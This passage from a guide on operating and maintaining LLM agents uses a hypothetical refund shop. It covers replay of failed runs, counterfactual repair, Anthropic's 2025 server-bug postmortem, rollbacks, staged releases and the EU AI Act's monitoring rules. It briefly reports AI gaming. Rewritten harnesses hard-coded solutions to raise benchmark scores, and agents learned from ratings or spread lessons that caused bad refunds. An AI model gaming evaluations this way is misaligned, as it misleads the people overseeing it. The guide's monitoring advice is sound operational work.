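Researchers have also measured interactions between the model and the harness. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), changing the model raised the score of one coding agent, pi, by 0.0095 and that of another, OpenCode, by 0.0003. OpenCode scored higher than pi with the first model and lower with the second. The differences are small but larger than the chance variation between repeated runs. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) found that a different harness made a GPT model worse at preparing scientific data for reuse but had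 no significant effect on Claude Opus. An operator therefore can't assume that a model upgrade that helped another company's agent will help its own.

Swapping a component can also have no effect because the agent no longer uses it. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied agents whose harnesses were repeatedly rewritten by another model to improve their scores. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, some rewritten harnesses contained ready-made solutions and no longer called the language model.

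### What the shop needs to have saved

The shop can replay old combinations only if it kept the old components.

| Component | What to save | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated version, reasoning effort and other settings | The same name may now lead to a different model |
| Instructions | The full text and the date of every edit | Nobody knows which wording was live in March |
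| Memory | Regular copies, with the source of each lesson | The shop can test only today's memory |
| Tools | The program version and what each call returned | The agent sees today's stock and delivery records |
| Task sample | Messages, photographs, order records and the date | Missing cases leave an unrepresentative sample |
| Scoring | The judge, its instructions and the written rules | A change of judge looks like a change in the agent |

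Even good records may not recreate the original conditions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the agent's original code without calling the model again, so any difference had to come from the environment. With the recorded settings, only 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

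Most of the original mismatches were superficial. In 25 of the 29, the first difference was in the expiry details of a login token, and 24 of those runs ended with the right data and test results. The other four of the 29 printed the right output and got the right test results but left different data in the database.

Two reconstructions that matched on every check could still behave differently afterwards. Liu and Lu gave two such reconstructions of the same run the same request for a password-reset code. The replies matched, but the reconstructions stored different data because their random-number generators were in different states. In another test on this run, one reconstruction accepted a login token that the other rejected. The study covers one old version of one benchmark, so these counts are weak evidence of how often a shop would meet the problem.

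*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes measuring how closely a restored state matches the original instead of assuming a match. It also recommends starting both versions from the same restored copy. Then a fault in the restoration affects both equally, although the comparison may still not apply to the original case.

### Replaying a single decision

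The component swap shows that the new memory caused the change, but not which of its 300 lessons was responsible. The shop could rerun whole cases, leaving out one lesson at a time, but as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out, reruns are expensive and can diverge later for unrelated reasons. Its method instead keeps everything before a decision fixed, changes only the text given to the model at that point, and samples the decision several times. If the refund agent refuses a claim in 17 of 20 samples with a certain lesson in its context and in 5 of 20 without it, that lesson is a likely cause of the refusals.

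The shop can also replace an action. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents pay refunds, cancel orders and correct the stock records. A second model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes a different action for it. The software restores the exact state before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent continues from there five times. The researchers then do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo:

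repair effect = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the new action and one of five after the original, the effect is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Without the placebo, the second model's measured effect would also include the run that would have succeeded anyway.

Thirteen models tried to repair 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest average effect, 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. The researchers had selected failures that the agents tended to repeat, so the results don't apply to one-off slips. A repair can succeed without changing the step that caused the failure. If the refund agent misreads a date at step 4, rereading the order at step 12 may still correct the outcome.

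### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

A shop can't swap anything inside its provider's data centres. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how the company traced three bugs there that made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025.

The first bug began on 5 August, when 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread traffic across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code during this period sent at least one message that reached the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than average.

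The second bug came from a misconfiguration on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in an answer, so an English reply might contain Thai characters or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third fault. In December 2024 engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token when it ran on Google's TPU chips, and they added the workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a different fault in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated factors, such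 as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The bugs had little effect on customers who used the models through other companies. At its peak, the routing error affected 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and fewer than 0.0004 per cent on Google Cloud. The other two bugs did not affect those platforms.

Anthropic already ran benchmarks and spot checks and released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations still missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests must also have made the decline harder to detect. If a fault ruins 0.8 per cent of the answers in a test of 1,000 questions, the score falls by at most 0.8 points, which is well within the noise. Each bug also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints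 did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

On 2 September, Anthropic rolled back the change that caused the second bug, and on 4 September it began correcting the routing. It rolled back the third change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September too, and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back that change for Sonnet 4, although it had never reproduced the bug there. When a change is easy to reverse, waiting for proof can do more harm than reversing it unnecessarily. Anthropic also switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on its live systems.

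The decline in Claude Code in spring 2026 began with decisions about the product. Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort to make the agent faster, and reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. The instruction to keep answers short had gone through several weeks of internal testing without a visible loss. Engineers identified its effect only when they removed lines from the agent's instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug that deleted old reasoning, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. The shop should therefore replay cases on the exact version its customers use, not on a test version with other experiments switched on.

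Operators often have to act before a provider knows the cause. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI used its status page to report a problem with GPT-6.1 Sol. Eight minutes later, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) named three affected parts of the API but gave no cause.

### Choosing a response

Narrowing the agent's permissions is often the fastest response, because it limits the damage whatever the cause. The shop might let the agent pay refunds of up to £50 and send larger requests to staff. If 15 per cent of its 400 daily requests exceed £50, staff get 60 more cases a day, or ten hours of work at ten minutes each.

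A second model could check the larger refunds instead. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs live, with one chance to replace an action before an irreversible step such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of the five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. The shop therefore has to test a supervisor on live intervention rather than on explaining past failures.

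A staged release limits the harm if a repair is faulty. The shop gives the new version 5 per cent of requests, or 20 a day, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the current version decides 90 per cent of requests correctly. If the new one gets only 80 per cent right, auditors will usually detect this within a week. If it gets 87 per cent right, they will need about seven weeks. A staged release is therefore useful for catching serious faults, but the shop needs a large replay to find small ones. The shop should also give the new version its own copy of the memory, so that faulty lessons can't reach the version that serves everyone else.

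The shop can also compare the two versions in a live experiment, as it did to test the memory. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes Online Experiments, a product from the monitoring software company Datadog that compares versions on production traffic instead of relying only on prepared tests. Datadog's *Agent Observability* describes tools that turn production traces into versioned datasets. Microsoft's service does this too and can limit the sample to traces from one version of the agent. The service also searches for better instructions, tools and models, and an engineer reviews the result before the team's release software runs a final set of tests. The operator still has to supply the sandboxed tools, the rules for release and the correct answers.

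Sometimes the shop should retire the agent, for instance if no available combination reaches the accuracy it needs, or if staff spend longer checking the agent than they would spend deciding the cases themselves. The shop then has to cancel the agent's access to payments and customer files and hand over unfinished cases. It should keep the traces for as long as customers can contest a decision.

### Why a rollback can fail

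The shop can return to March's model only if the provider still offers it. Otherwise it has to find the closest substitute, or adjust its instructions until the new model performs well enough on the old cases. An operator that runs an open-weight model can keep its own copy, which no provider can withdraw. Without the old model, the shop also can't produce the top row of the table. It could still compare the two memories using the new model (80 and 70 per cent), but it couldn't measure the effect of changing the model. It should therefore run all four combinations while both models are available.

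Restoring an old memory can fail because bad lessons spread. Suppose that on 10 April the refund agent stores the lesson "pay any customer who mentions a lawyer". By June it has used this lesson to write four broader ones, and the agent that answers the shop's email has copied two of them. If the shop restores only the refund agent's memory from 31 March, the email agent may soon pass those two lessons back. The refund agent may also relearn the original lesson from transcripts of its old cases.

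The March copy lacks everything useful the agent has learned since, and still contains the 30-day return limit that the shop changed on 1 June. If each lesson has a record of the cases and lessons it came from, the shop can delete only the false lesson and everything derived from it. If further training has put the false lesson into the model's weights, the shop has to go back to earlier weights or train again.

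A rollback doesn't correct wrongful refusals or recover money the agent has already paid out. The shop has to find those cases in the traces and review them separately.

### Setting limits before a change

After weeks of work on an update, a team may be tempted to call a 3-point loss acceptable. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) procedure for makers of medical devices moves this decision earlier. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and includes an assessment of their impact. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

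A shop doesn't need permission from the FDA, but it can write a similar plan. The plan might require the shop to replay 1,000 disputes with each new version of the model and release the update only if the results rule out a loss of more than 3 points. Suppose the new version corrects 40 decisions but gets 50 wrong that the old version got right, a net loss of 1 point. The 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.9, so the update just passes. With only 250 disputes and the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.7, and the update would fail. It would have passed under a rule that blocked only statistically significant losses, and under such a rule a smaller test makes a worse version more likely to pass.

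The plan can set limits for permissions and rollbacks in the same way. For example, it can cap refunds as soon as an audit finds that more than 15 per cent of approvals were wrong. Some causes, such as an unannounced change by the provider, won't be in the plan, so the shop also needs a rule for unexplained alarms.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates several of these matters, but mostly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that interviews applicants, like Zara, would probably be classed as high-risk if a company used it in the EU, though the refund agent probably would not.

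Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must base this work on a written monitoring plan. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan.

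Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' later inputs. A related problem arose in Shao and colleagues' simulation, where the agent learned from a high rating to issue bad refunds.

Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The FDA's approach is similar. The Act doesn't specify whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn" when it stores notes, so its provider would be wise to document what the agent's memory may change.

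Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. A seeded-error test would show whether they catch its mistakes. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The company using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the company relies on the agent's stated reasons, it should first test whether those reasons are true.

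The Omnibus postponed the main requirements, including Articles 14 and 15, to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 43, 72 and 86 are outside the postponed sections, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so the duty may have little practical effect before the later dates.

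Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing an agent's model might count as a significant design change, so providers have another reason to keep a dated record of each update.

### Cost, privacy and split records

Keeping every trace can be too expensive. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. It argues that storing and processing records of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical. It recommends recording less detail and monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than those that, say, summarise meetings.

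Keeping only a sample of traces makes individual complaints harder to investigate. If the shop keeps one trace in ten, it gets 1,200 a month, which is plenty for a replay. But when a customer contests a refusal, there is a 90 per cent chance that the trace was not kept. The shop could instead keep every trace for 60 days, by which time most complaints have arrived, and then keep only a random tenth plus the contested cases.

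Automatic checks also add to running costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, once added 23 per cent to computing costs. The company reduced this to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on the small share that looks risky. For example, if the light check adds 0.5 per cent and the thorough one 23 per cent, and 2 per cent of traffic needs both, the total is 0.5 + 0.02 × 23, or about 1 per cent. This method relies on the light check to flag risky cases, so the shop should also send a few random cases to the thorough check.

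People still have to judge what the checks flag. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this work with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 per cent of analysts in monitoring centres report burnout. A reviewer of the bank's agents would also need to know enough about lending to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

Traces contain names, addresses and sometimes photographs of people's homes. Srikumar and Nguyen want the format to include rules from the start on what companies log, who can read it and how long they keep it. Microsoft's tool removes private content from its datasets by default, but removal can make a replay unreliable. If the customer's address is missing, the agent can't compare it with the courier's record and may refuse a claim it would have paid. Giving each address its own invented replacement, used throughout the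 file, avoids this.

Different companies often hold different parts of a trace. The shop has the orders and payments, a software supplier may have the instructions and tool calls, and the model provider has the raw reasoning and knows which server answered. In August 2025, only Anthropic could have found the routing error in its records. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it read. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system will need written agreements with its suppliers specifying what information and technical access they will give it. The refund shop can ask for similar terms before it signs a contract, including dated model versions, a request number that both companies record, and several months' notice before the provider withdraws a model.
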